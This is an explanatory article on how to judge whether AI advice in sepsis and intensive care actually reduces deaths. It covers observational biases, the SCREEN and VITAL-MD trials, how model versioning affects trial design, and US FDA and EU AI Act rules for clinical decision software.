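### Bedside tests of the AI Clinician

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the next step, a silent-mode test at two British hospital groups in which the system processed patients' data but the doctors on duty did not see its advice. Off-duty ICU doctors reviewed the cases instead.

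It is still unknown whether the AI Clinician's advice would reduce deaths. Imperial College London's planned feasibility study, *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four ICUs, with 64 participants. It is meant to prepare for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. In early 2026, more than seven years after the original paper, the registry listed XP2 as not yet enrolling.

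### Imitating a trial with old records

Researchers can avoid some of these errors with target trial emulation. They first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome it would measure. Then they imitate that trial as closely as the records allow.

Starting follow-up at the wrong time can make a treatment look effective when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 patients have septic shock and vasopressin has no effect on survival. In the first 12 hours, 100 of them die without receiving it. Doctors then give it to half of the 900 survivors, and 20% of each half die later. If we compare all treated patients with all untreated patients, we find 90 deaths among 450 treated patients (20%) and 190 among 550 untreated patients (35%). Vasopressin appears to reduce deaths only because patients had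 to survive 12 hours to get it. In a trial that compared starting vasopressin at hour 12 with not giving it, patients would enter at hour 12, and the death rate would be 20% in both groups.

Writing down the trial also exposes exclusions that no real trial could make. Komorowski and colleagues left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive. That is a sensible aim, but the researchers identified these patients partly by whether they died within a day of the end of the recorded data, which a trial couldn't know when enrolling them.

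Even a perfect imitation of a trial lacks random assignment, so it can't balance the groups for differences that the record leaves out. In the earlier example with 1,000 easy and hard cases, the 100 hard cases that look easy on paper would still bias the result. Some of the missing information concerns whether a patient could have survived at all. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that current AI models can't distinguish sepsis that doctors could reverse from sepsis that is part of dying. If doctors treat the two differently, a program may attribute deaths to a treatment when the patients would have died anyway.

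### Breathing support and vasopressin

Lu and colleagues applied a concordance comparison to advice from a language model combined with a program that estimates how a patient would fare under different treatments. The system chose between two kinds of breathing support that don't require a tube in the windpipe, either a high flow of oxygen through the nose or air pushed in through a tight mask. Gao and colleagues report that in 1,261 ICU encounters, patients whose treatment agreed with the advice had a lower risk of death and were less likely to need a ventilator.

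This could be a real benefit, but we would also expect it if the system and the doctors agreed mainly about easier cases. Doctors choose between the two partly by watching how hard the patient is working to breathe and whether they can tolerate a mask. A language model that reads the notes might pick up more of this than a model limited to numbers. But notes can also reveal what the doctor has already decided, so the model may agree with the doctor because it has read the plan. A trial that randomly showed or hid the advice would avoid this problem.

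The vasopressin rule described earlier (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. At least 56% of patients therefore never received vasopressin even though the rule recommended it. The records show how those patients fared without the drug, but researchers have to estimate how they would have fared with it from patients who seem similar and did receive it.

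Those other patients may not be similar enough. Doctors typically waited to give vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose was almost twice as high as the rule required. Many patients who got vasopressin were therefore already very sick, which could make the drug look harmful in a crude comparison. Adjusting for recorded severity helps, but researchers can't be sure that it removes all the bias without overcorrecting.

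*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluates the AI's recommendations using both estimates of their value from patient records and experts' ratings of each possible combination of treatments. Expert ratings don't depend on which patients survived, so they avoid the bias in concordance comparisons. But they measure only agreement with experts, which is a weak test where the best treatment is uncertain. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, has a leadership position and equity in Bayesian Health, the company behind the sepsis flag described earlier.

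### A benefit that came from an assumption

Researchers can use a computer model to estimate how many lives an AI would save, even if nobody has measured its effect on deaths. In *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) calculated whether VC-MORS, a Korean ICU alert that scores each patient's risk of dying within the next six hours, would be worth its cost. In an earlier study, VC-MORS had identified 55.1% of the patients it was meant to identify.

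To get from prediction to survival, Lee and colleagues assumed that a correct alert would reduce a patient's risk of death by 15%. That figure came from studies of ICUs with trained intensive care specialists and of remote monitoring by specialists. The calculation was then simple:

Deaths with the AI = usual deaths × (0.551 × 0.85 + 0.449) = usual deaths × 0.917

The 8.3% reduction in ICU deaths attributed to the AI is therefore an assumption. In a unit where 20% of patients die, it would mean about 17 lives saved per 1,000 patients, four times the gain in the invented example in the previous section. But a specialist examines patients, chooses treatments and supervises other staff, whereas VC-MORS only draws attention to a risk, so each correct alert is unlikely to help as much as a specialist does.

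On these assumptions, the alert costs 8.37 million won (about $6,200) for each additional year of life in full health, well below the Korean threshold of 40 million won. Lee and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that it is cost-effective. That probability also depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If their simulations used the spread they list for the 15% reduction, that spread alone would mean the alert reduced deaths in roughly four out of five simulations.

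The model also includes no separate cost for false alarms, and the price of 1.2 million won per admission came from the alert's developer, AITRICS, which employs some of the paper's authors. Lee and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that VC-MORS reduces deaths. The result is still useful for judging how large a benefit the alert would need to be worth buying. The alert remained cost-effective when they assumed only a 5% reduction in deaths. A trial could test for the assumed 8.3% reduction with about 8,900 patients per group, if 20% died without the alert.

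### What records are good for

Records are most useful for choosing which advice to test. Gottesman and colleagues recommend looking for the best of the treatments doctors already use and suggesting small changes to current practice. Earlier vasopressin is a good candidate because doctors already give the drug, its timing varies, and a trial could randomise patients to earlier or later treatment. A policy that differs from everything in the records might be better, but the records contain almost no evidence about it.

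Researchers can also use past records to check the AI's advice for obvious dangers before any patient is at risk. For example, the AI might advise withholding treatment while blood pressure is very low, or giving more fluid to a patient whose lungs are already full of fluid. Clinicians can recognise many of these dangers without knowing whether the patient survived.

Researchers can also check whether the advice stays the same when they rebuild the model. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the step that sorts patients into groups, changing only its random starting point. The new policies matched the original on 26% of treatment choices. When they doubled the number of groups, agreement fell to 14%. If a patient's recommended dose depends on that random starting point, her doctors have little reason to follow it, and researchers should fix the model before spending money on a trial.

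Once the advice is stable and free of obvious dangers, records can help researchers plan the trial. Running the AI on recent patients' records shows how often its advice would differ from usual care, and how many of those patients died. Researchers need both figures to decide which patients to enrol and how many.

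## How can a change in deaths be credited to the AI's advice?

The safest way is to randomly choose which patients' clinicians receive the AI's advice, compare deaths in the two groups over the same months, and record how the clinicians responded to the advice. Hospitals usually turn the software on for everyone instead, train staff at the same time, and compare deaths with the year before. Other comparisons are possible once a system is in use, but each is prone to a particular error that can easily be as large as the benefit.

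### Before and after the switch-on

COMPOSER, the sepsis prediction system, alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER was switched on with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The published benefit is 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) because it is measured against the 11.4% mortality that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER.

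The direct comparison gives an estimate of about 9 lives saved, while the comparison with the forecast gives 22. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a predicted rise in deaths that was not observed. The predicted rise is plausible, since the 145 days ran from early December to the end of April, and the forecast accounted for the season and for how sick the patients were. But the only earlier winter months in the data came from 2021 and 2022, when COVID-19 was filling hospitals, so the forecast may have predicted too many deaths. Both departments switched COMPOSER on, so there was no comparison group from the same winter. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

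An alert can also lower the death rate by adding milder cases to the count (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*). Suppose 10 of 100 patients with sepsis die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose 11 more patients, all of whom would have recovered anyway. Mortality drops from 10% to 9%, although the same 10 people die. San Diego recorded about 11% more patients with sepsis per day after it switched on its alert. Winter could explain the increase, and the patients were about as sick on arrival as before, so added milder cases probably had little effect on the death rate there.

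A larger study from 2026 has the same weakness. Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the software notified the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and by 18% after it. Part of the fall therefore came from a healthier mix of patients, and differences that the records don't capture may account for more of it.

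The same doubt applies to older warning scores. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, mentions a pooled analysis that found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals adopted such scores, but most of the underlying studies were not randomised.

### Fast and slow responses to the same alert

Researchers can also compare patients whose clinicians responded quickly to an alert with patients whose clinicians didn't. The 18% reduction in deaths reported for the Bayesian Health alerts comes from a comparison of this kind, in a study of TREWS, the system from which those alerts developed. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the study included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points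 lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study provides little evidence about care without the AI. Another problem is that staff may respond more slowly on a busy ward. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that a small or overwhelmed team could worsen a patient's chances with or without an alert.

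An invented example shows how large this error could be. Suppose the alerts have no effect on deaths, and 1,000 patients arrive on calm shifts and 1,000 on overstretched ones. On calm shifts, 13% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. On overstretched shifts, 20% die and staff confirm 30% promptly. Then 164 of the 1,100 patients with prompt confirmation die (14.9%), compared with 166 of the other 900 (18.4%). The death rate is 19% lower in the prompt group, about the same relative reduction as in the TREWS study.

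The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but that doesn't correct for how busy the staff were. The error could also go the other way, because clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when the patient is obviously very ill, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is.

### Comparisons within the same months

Using a comparison group from the same period removes most of the risk of mistaking a trend over time for an effect of the AI. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients in four hospital units. Staff in some units received alerts, while in others the software created alerts but didn't send them. With only four units, though, a difference in deaths could easily come from the units having different nurses, doctors or patients.

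Another method, called regression discontinuity, compares patients just above and just below the alert's threshold. Suppose an alert goes out at a score of 60. A patient who peaks at 61 is hardly sicker than one who peaks at 59, but only the first triggers the alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 60, the alert is the likely cause. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method to the Epic index in four units of one hospital. The method doesn't require a comparison ward without the alert or data from an earlier year. But it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and those with the highest scores may respond differently. Too few patients score near the threshold to show an effect on deaths, and the study's main outcome was the escalation of care, such as a call to the rapid response team.

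### Randomising patients, clinicians or units

Random assignment deals with these errors but introduces contamination, in which the AI's advice also influences care in the comparison group. If a share *c* of the benefit reaches that group, the measured benefit shrinks by that share, and the trial needs about 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)² times as many patients to detect it. For example, if half the benefit reaches the comparison group, a reduction of 2 percentage points would be measured as 1 point, and the trial would need about four times as many patients.

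Randomising whole ICUs prevents most of this contamination, but it can require more patients than randomising individuals, even after allowing for contamination. In the earlier example, with 500 patients per unit, it required six times as many. Randomising individuals would need the larger trial only if contamination passed on more than about 59% of the benefit to the control group. A trial with contamination would still understate the benefit, however many patients it enrolled.

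How much the AI's advice affects the care of patients in the control group depends on the type of advice. A doctor who learns from an AI to check kidney function before prescribing a certain antibiotic will probably do so for all patients. But a warning that one patient's blood has grown a resistant bacterium doesn't help the doctor treat anyone else. Trials of patient-specific warnings can therefore randomise patients, while trials of general advice should randomise clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial, or units, as in CONCERN.

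A less familiar kind of contamination makes the AI look better than it is. A nurse who is used to receiving alerts may take their absence as reassurance. If her patient is in the comparison group, the software sends no alerts, so she may notice deterioration later than she would have before the trial. A simple remedy is to show in each patient's record whether the AI's output is switched on.

### The SCREEN trial

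Hospital managers often prefer a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually gets the software and trainers can cover a few units at a time. The largest such trial of a sepsis alert is SCREEN, which analysed 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021.

The alert used no machine learning. It gave one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and fired when a patient had at least two points within 12 hours. The bedside nurse then saw a message to notify the doctor, who had to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. For the first two months the alert ran silently on every ward. Researchers then switched it on in five wards at a time, in random order, until all had it. Each step was meant to last two months, but the researchers extended two steps to three months because admissions fell during the pandemic.

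Critical Care Reviews reports the results. In the table, the adjusted figures for deaths and vasopressors are relative risks, and the others are odds ratios.

| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
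| ICU admission | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| Emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The death rates were almost identical before adjustment, but after adjustment deaths were 15% lower, or one fewer death for every 206 patients. There were also more *C. difficile* infections, which would make sense if the alerts led to more antibiotics, since antibiotics can trigger them. Among patients who set off an alert, 81% received new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72% when they couldn't. But resistant bacteria became less common, which doesn't fit that explanation.

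The increases in emergency calls and dialysis are harder to dismiss because they remained after the adjustments for the pandemic and other changes. Anyone who trusts those adjustments enough to credit the alerts with fewer deaths should also take seriously the possibility that the alerts caused harm.

### How equal death rates can hide a benefit

In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the intervention come from the early months, and most patients with it come from the later months. COVID-19 spread during SCREEN, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had it on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The alert group also had more patients with weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%).

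In the invented trial below, mortality without alerts rises from 2.5% early on to 4% later, and the alerts cut deaths by 15% throughout.

| | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 500 of 20,000 (2.5%) | 213 of 10,000 (2.1%) |
| Late months | 400 of 10,000 (4.0%) | 680 of 20,000 (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 900 of 30,000 (3.0%) | 893 of 30,000 (3.0%) |

The benefit disappears in the bottom row because two-thirds of the patients with alerts were admitted in the months with higher death rates. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with patients grouped by month instead of by clinic.

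To estimate the alerts' benefit, researchers have to estimate how much the risk of death rose during the trial for reasons unrelated to the alerts. In the example, patients without alerts were 60% more likely to die late in the trial than early on, and allowing for that gives the correct relative risk of 0.85. The same deaths would give a relative risk of 0.99 if the analysis assumed no rise, 0.91 if it assumed a 30% rise, and 0.79 if it assumed that the risk had doubled. The alerts could therefore look useless, modestly helpful or very effective, depending on the assumed rise.

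Deaths with and without live alerts are hard to compare near the start and end of the SCREEN trial. No ward had live alerts in the first months, and every ward had them in the last months. Just before the final wards switched to live alerts, only five wards without them were left for comparison. If those five happened to have unusually sick patients, the late months would look deadlier than they were, and the alerts would look more effective than they were.

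Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in their *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, expected COVID-19 wards to be over-represented in the alert group and planned to adjust for them. They also planned to treat the trial's periods as random effects, which pulls the estimate for each period towards the average. If the model therefore adjusted for only part of a real rise in deaths over the trial, the published result would understate the alerts' benefit.

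A rough check suggests that COVID-19 could account for the gap. If the relative risk of 0.85 is right, about 3.7% of the alert group would have died without alerts, 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The alert group also had 6.6 more COVID-19 patients per 100 patients. Those extra patients alone would explain the gap if their death rate was about 9 percentage points higher than other ward patients', which is quite plausible for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 at the time.

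Contamination probably hid some of the benefit too, because nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of the comparison patients who triggered them, compared with 73% in the alert group. This happened partly because patients moved between wards but the researchers counted them under their first ward.

A real reduction in deaths is therefore more likely than it appears from the crude figures, but this conclusion depends on a large correction made during a pandemic. If a trial had randomised half of the wards to live alerts for the whole period, both groups would have faced the same pandemic. With only 43 wards, chance differences between the groups would have been a greater risk, but researchers could have reduced them by matching similar wards before randomising.

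### The AI or everything that came with it

Even a perfect trial credits the reduction in deaths to whatever the researchers switched on, and that is usually more than software. In SCREEN, staff on each ward received training before their alerts went live. Dashboards tracked whether nurses acknowledged alerts within 15 minutes and doctors within 30, and managers received reports every two weeks. Managers who checked that often on how quickly staff looked at patients with low blood pressure might have saved some lives without any alert. (The hospitals also ran a sepsis awareness campaign, but it reached all wards, so it can't explain a difference between them.)

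The New Jersey researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said in RWJBarnabas Health's announcement that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

A hospital that plans to buy the AI and give patients the extra attention that comes with it may not care which of the two reduces deaths. But if the extra attention accounts for most of the reduction, the hospital could get most of the benefit without the AI. A trial with three groups could separate the two effects. In a hypothetical ICU trial of this kind, senior doctors review one patient in ten each day in two of the groups.

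| Group | Who gets an extra review | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Nobody | 20.0% |
| Extra attention | Patients picked at random | 19.2% |
| Extra attention guided by AI | Patients picked by the AI | 18.8% |

Of the 1.2-percentage-point difference between the top and bottom rows, 0.8 points came from having a senior doctor look at more patients and only 0.4 from the AI's choice of which patients. In a trial without the middle group, all 1.2 points would be credited to the AI. For a language model that suggests treatments, clinicians in a fair middle group might get the same treatment checklist and the same time to think about it. However, the difference between the last two rows is small, so detecting it would take a huge number of patients.

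### Silent mode and a log of each step

Running the AI silently for the comparison group takes few extra resources and makes a trial much more informative. SCREEN did this, and so did CONCERN, according to a copy of its registry entry at Syfrah. Researchers can then compare patients who triggered a visible alert with patients who would have triggered one, and see how often staff found the problem on their own. If doctors in the comparison group had already ordered the right antibiotic in 90% of the cases where the AI would have suggested it, there was little left for the advice to improve.

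Comparing only alerted patients can mislead, because a live AI can change who triggers an alert. Nurses who expect alerts may measure vital signs more often and pick up milder cases, or early treatment may prevent a later alert. In SCREEN, 14.6% of patients triggered an alert in the live group and 17.6% in the silent group, so the alerted patients in the two groups may not have been comparable. The main comparison should therefore still include everyone in both groups.

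A good log records each step from the AI's advice to the patient's survival. For each suggestion, it should include the exact wording, when it appeared, who opened it, whether they accepted it, their reason if they didn't, and when the patient received the treatment. For the comparison group, the log can include the suggestions hidden from clinicians and the same treatment times. For the invented patient with septic shock, the log might show that the AI suggested a different antibiotic at 02:10, a doctor read the suggestion at 02:40, and the patient got the first dose at 05:30. If many patients waited that long after a doctor read the suggestion, the problem would be the drug's delivery rather than the AI.

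Researchers can also use such records to check whether a reported fall in deaths is believable. The table shows the number of deaths apparently prevented divided by the number of extra patients who received some treatment or review. The figures for SCREEN assume that only patients who triggered an alert could benefit, as its researchers did when they planned the trial.

| Study | Extra care per 100 patients | Fewer deaths per 100 patients | Fewer deaths per extra patient treated or reviewed | Death rate without the system |
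|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | 5.0 more received the full package of sepsis care | 1.9 | 0.38 | 11.4% |
| Rapid response calls | 12.2 more had a call to the team | 3.3 (adjusted) | 0.27 | 23.1% |
| SCREEN, alerted patients | 8.6 more received new antibiotics | 3.3 | 0.39 | 8.2% |

In San Diego, each extra 100 patients who received the full package would have to account for 38 fewer deaths. Only about 11 in every 100 patients with sepsis were expected to die, so even a treatment that prevented every death couldn't achieve this in average patients. The other two rows have the same problem.

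The AI's advice could still account for the whole fall in deaths. The extra care may have gone to the sickest patients, and staff may have treated other patients sooner or watched them more closely, which these measures miss. But the simplest explanation is that part of the apparent fall had another cause or was not real. With a complete log, researchers could tell these possibilities apart much better.

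### VITAL-MD's plan to study what staff did

VITAL-MD is a stepped-wedge trial designed to isolate the effect of the DeepCARS software and trace how it works. DeepCARS uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. Four Korean hospitals replaced their usual warning scores with DeepCARS one after another between April 2025 and March 2026. They added no staff and set the alert threshold to keep the number of alerts about the same. If cardiac arrests fall, extra staff or many more alerts can't be the reason, although the hospitals did train their staff to use the scores.

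This differs from the earlier systems that Kim and colleagues mention. In the Advance Alert Monitor, nurses working off site reviewed the alerts. In a randomised trial called CoMET, simply displaying an AI's risk estimates did not improve outcomes.

Before each hospital switched, DeepCARS ran silently and only a research coordinator could see the scores, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients the same way before and after the switch. They left a seven-day gap at each switch and will exclude patients exposed to both periods from the main analysis. Their model gives each period its own estimate instead of pulling that estimate towards the average. But with only four hospitals, a bad winter in one could still distort the result.

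The researchers also plan to study the actions that might explain any benefit, such as consulting critical care specialists, giving stronger antibiotics or moving patients to the ICU earlier. This evidence will be weaker because the hospitals switched at randomly assigned times, but patients were not randomly assigned to see a specialist. Doctors call specialists for the sickest patients, so the consultations could look harmful even if they save lives.

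Rapid response teams may respond to an alert by recommending a do-not-resuscitate order, which is one of the recorded actions. The trial's main outcome is cardiac arrest that requires resuscitation, so a patient who dies with such an order would not count. If DeepCARS led to more of these orders, the number of arrests counted would fall even if no one lived longer. The researchers are collecting data on the orders and on all hospital deaths, so they should be able to check this.

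Results are due in 2027. Comparing them with an earlier non-randomised trial of DeepCARS, which found 35% lower in-hospital mortality, will help show how much study design affects the result. VUNO, which makes the software, employs some of the people who wrote the protocol, but independent statisticians will analyse the results.

### When the model changes during the trial

VITAL-MD used a single version of DeepCARS throughout, which makes its result easy to interpret. A trial that freezes a language model risks testing an outdated product, while updating the model gives a result for a mixture of versions. That result is hardest to interpret in a stepped-wedge trial, where an update may arrive just as most units are starting to use the AI.

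Suppose that in the invented trial above, an early version of the software cuts deaths by 5%, and an updated version used in the late months cuts them by 20%. The trial's overall relative risk would be about 0.84, which matches neither version's effect. The researchers also couldn't be sure that the update caused the improvement, because staff would have had more practice with the software by the late months.

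The best solution is to keep randomising each time a new version arrives. Some patients or units continue without visible advice, and researchers compare patients treated with the new version only with others from the same months. The new version can be added as another group, as in the continuing trials described earlier, so that patients are randomly assigned to the old version, the new one or neither. Using comparison patients from before the update would save money but bring back the before-and-after error.

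Many updates may not need a trial of that size. Researchers can run the new version alongside the old one, without showing clinicians its advice, and see where the two versions differ. If the advice differs for only 5% of patients, the update can hardly affect the other 95%, unless it changes how much clinicians trust the software. A small follow-up trial could randomise only the patients for whom the advice differs. If the new version only rewords the same advice, checking that clinicians understand it and act on it as often as before may be enough.

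Crediting a change in deaths to the AI's advice requires knowing which version of the model produced each suggestion. A supplier can change a model without changing its name, and the hospital can change the instructions it sends to the model. A trial should therefore log the exact version, the instructions and the date of every change, and the contract with the supplier should require advance notice of updates. Researchers should also decide before the trial starts whether they are testing one fixed model or a policy of always using the latest approved one. Testing the policy may be more useful to a hospital that expects to keep updating, but the result would be weak evidence of how well any single version works.

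## Who decides whether and how clinicians may use these suggestions?

Regulators decide which products companies may sell for treating patients, hospitals decide which ones to install, and clinicians decide whether to act on a suggestion. But doctors can also ask a chatbot on their own phones, where regulators and hospitals have little control. American clinicians already consult AI on a large scale, and it is still unclear how this affects their patients.

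### Installed systems and private consultations

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time the clinicians asked 270 million questions, or about 284 each. About 52% of the questions were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% were about diagnosis.

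Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, says that clinicians often use the tool in areas where they have no specific expertise. Help may be most valuable in those areas, but clinicians are also least likely to notice a wrong answer there. The study measured use of the tool but not patient outcomes.

A hospital can also install a language model in its own record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own computers. The model can read a patient's record, the hospital's documents and medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information and get help with notes.

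The hospital that installs a system can choose the version, record each suggestion and switch the system off. When a doctor consults a chatbot independently, the hospital usually has no record of the answer. The answer also depends on what the doctor types. If the doctor asks about low blood pressure but doesn't mention that the patient's lungs are filling with fluid, the chatbot may recommend a treatment that is reasonable for the question but wrong for the patient.

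### When American law treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, software that gives treatment advice is generally a medical device unless it passes a four-part test that Congress wrote into law in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the test, although the explanation isn't legally binding. Software is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

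1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

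Suppose the invented patient's blood pressure is falling and her doctor asks a chatbot what dose of norepinephrine to give. If the chatbot reads her arterial line directly, it fails the first condition, because the FDA counts even hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. But it may meet the condition if the doctor types in a single blood pressure, because one reading is ordinary medical information.

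A single recommended dose would probably fail the third condition. Since January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A vasopressor dose seldom qualifies, because doctors could reasonably choose a different dose, more fluid or a second drug. Lawyers point out in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

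The developer could meet the third condition by offering a ranked list of options, but that wouldn't fix the problem with the fourth. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency's closest example is software that looks for signs of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote. The FDA classes that software as a device, so it would almost certainly class the vasopressor chatbot as one too.

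The FDA would treat other ICU suggestions differently. The first four rows of the table closely follow the FDA's examples, and the last row is an inference from them.

| What the software does | Likely treatment under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Finds the guideline that fits the patient's diagnosis | Exempt if the clinician has time to review the source |
| Lists several options for fluids, using daily blood results | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
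| Recommends one antibiotic, using symptoms and history | Not enforced if only one antibiotic is appropriate and the other conditions hold |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Regulated device |
| Recommends a vasopressor dose while blood pressure is falling | Regulated device |

The FDA doesn't define a time-critical decision by a set number of minutes or hours. At a town hall in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that use in an ICU doesn't by itself make software a device. They also said a warning about harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the test, and a language model can pass if it lets clinicians properly review the basis for its advice.

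That last requirement could be hard to meet. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer discloses training it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the software still doesn't meet the requirement, partly because doctors can't see which facts influenced the advice or whether the training patients resemble their own. The developer of a general language model would struggle to describe its training data in that much detail. It could have the model cite a guideline instead, but being able to review the basis for advice offers only limited protection. In the experiment with CORA described earlier, physicians accepted 65% of wrong corrections when they thought a citation supported them.

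FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it isn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation. That seems right for intensive care, where many decisions are urgent.

Because the test depends on what the developer intends the software to do, a doctor can freely ask a general chatbot for a vasopressor dose even though nobody has tested it for that purpose. A company that designs and tests a product to suggest the same dose faces the strictest rules. Some critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including former commissioner Scott Gottlieb, worried that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid regulation, according to the National Law Review.

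### European rules and their dates

The European Union would regulate the vasopressor chatbot both as a medical device and as AI. The device rules, which already apply, put software that informs treatment decisions in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death. An independent body must assess such software before the company can sell it. Because the device rules require this assessment, the chatbot also counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

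The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's developer and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a risk, the hospital must suspend its use and notify the developer and authorities.

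These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national assessment arrangements.

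Systems already on the market by August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell the chatbot to private hospitals in 2027 and avoid the new duties for years by leaving its design largely unchanged. This could discourage the company from making major updates that would improve the product.

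The AI Act already requires hospitals to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The device rules and the AI Act overlap, so one assessment will cover both. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements can be relaxed because device law already gives equal protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, this could affect the developer's duties under Article 14 but not hospitals' duties under Article 26, which is not on the list of articles the Commission can limit.

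A larger change may follow from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend both medical device law and the list that links it to the AI Act. If medical devices moved to the section of that list that covers products such as aircraft, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply to them directly.

A hospital can also take on the developer's duties without meaning to. If it connects a general chatbot to its patient records and tells the chatbot to recommend vasopressor doses, it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the hospital may then count as the provider, which has to show the system is safe. The original company doesn't have to hand over technical documents if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

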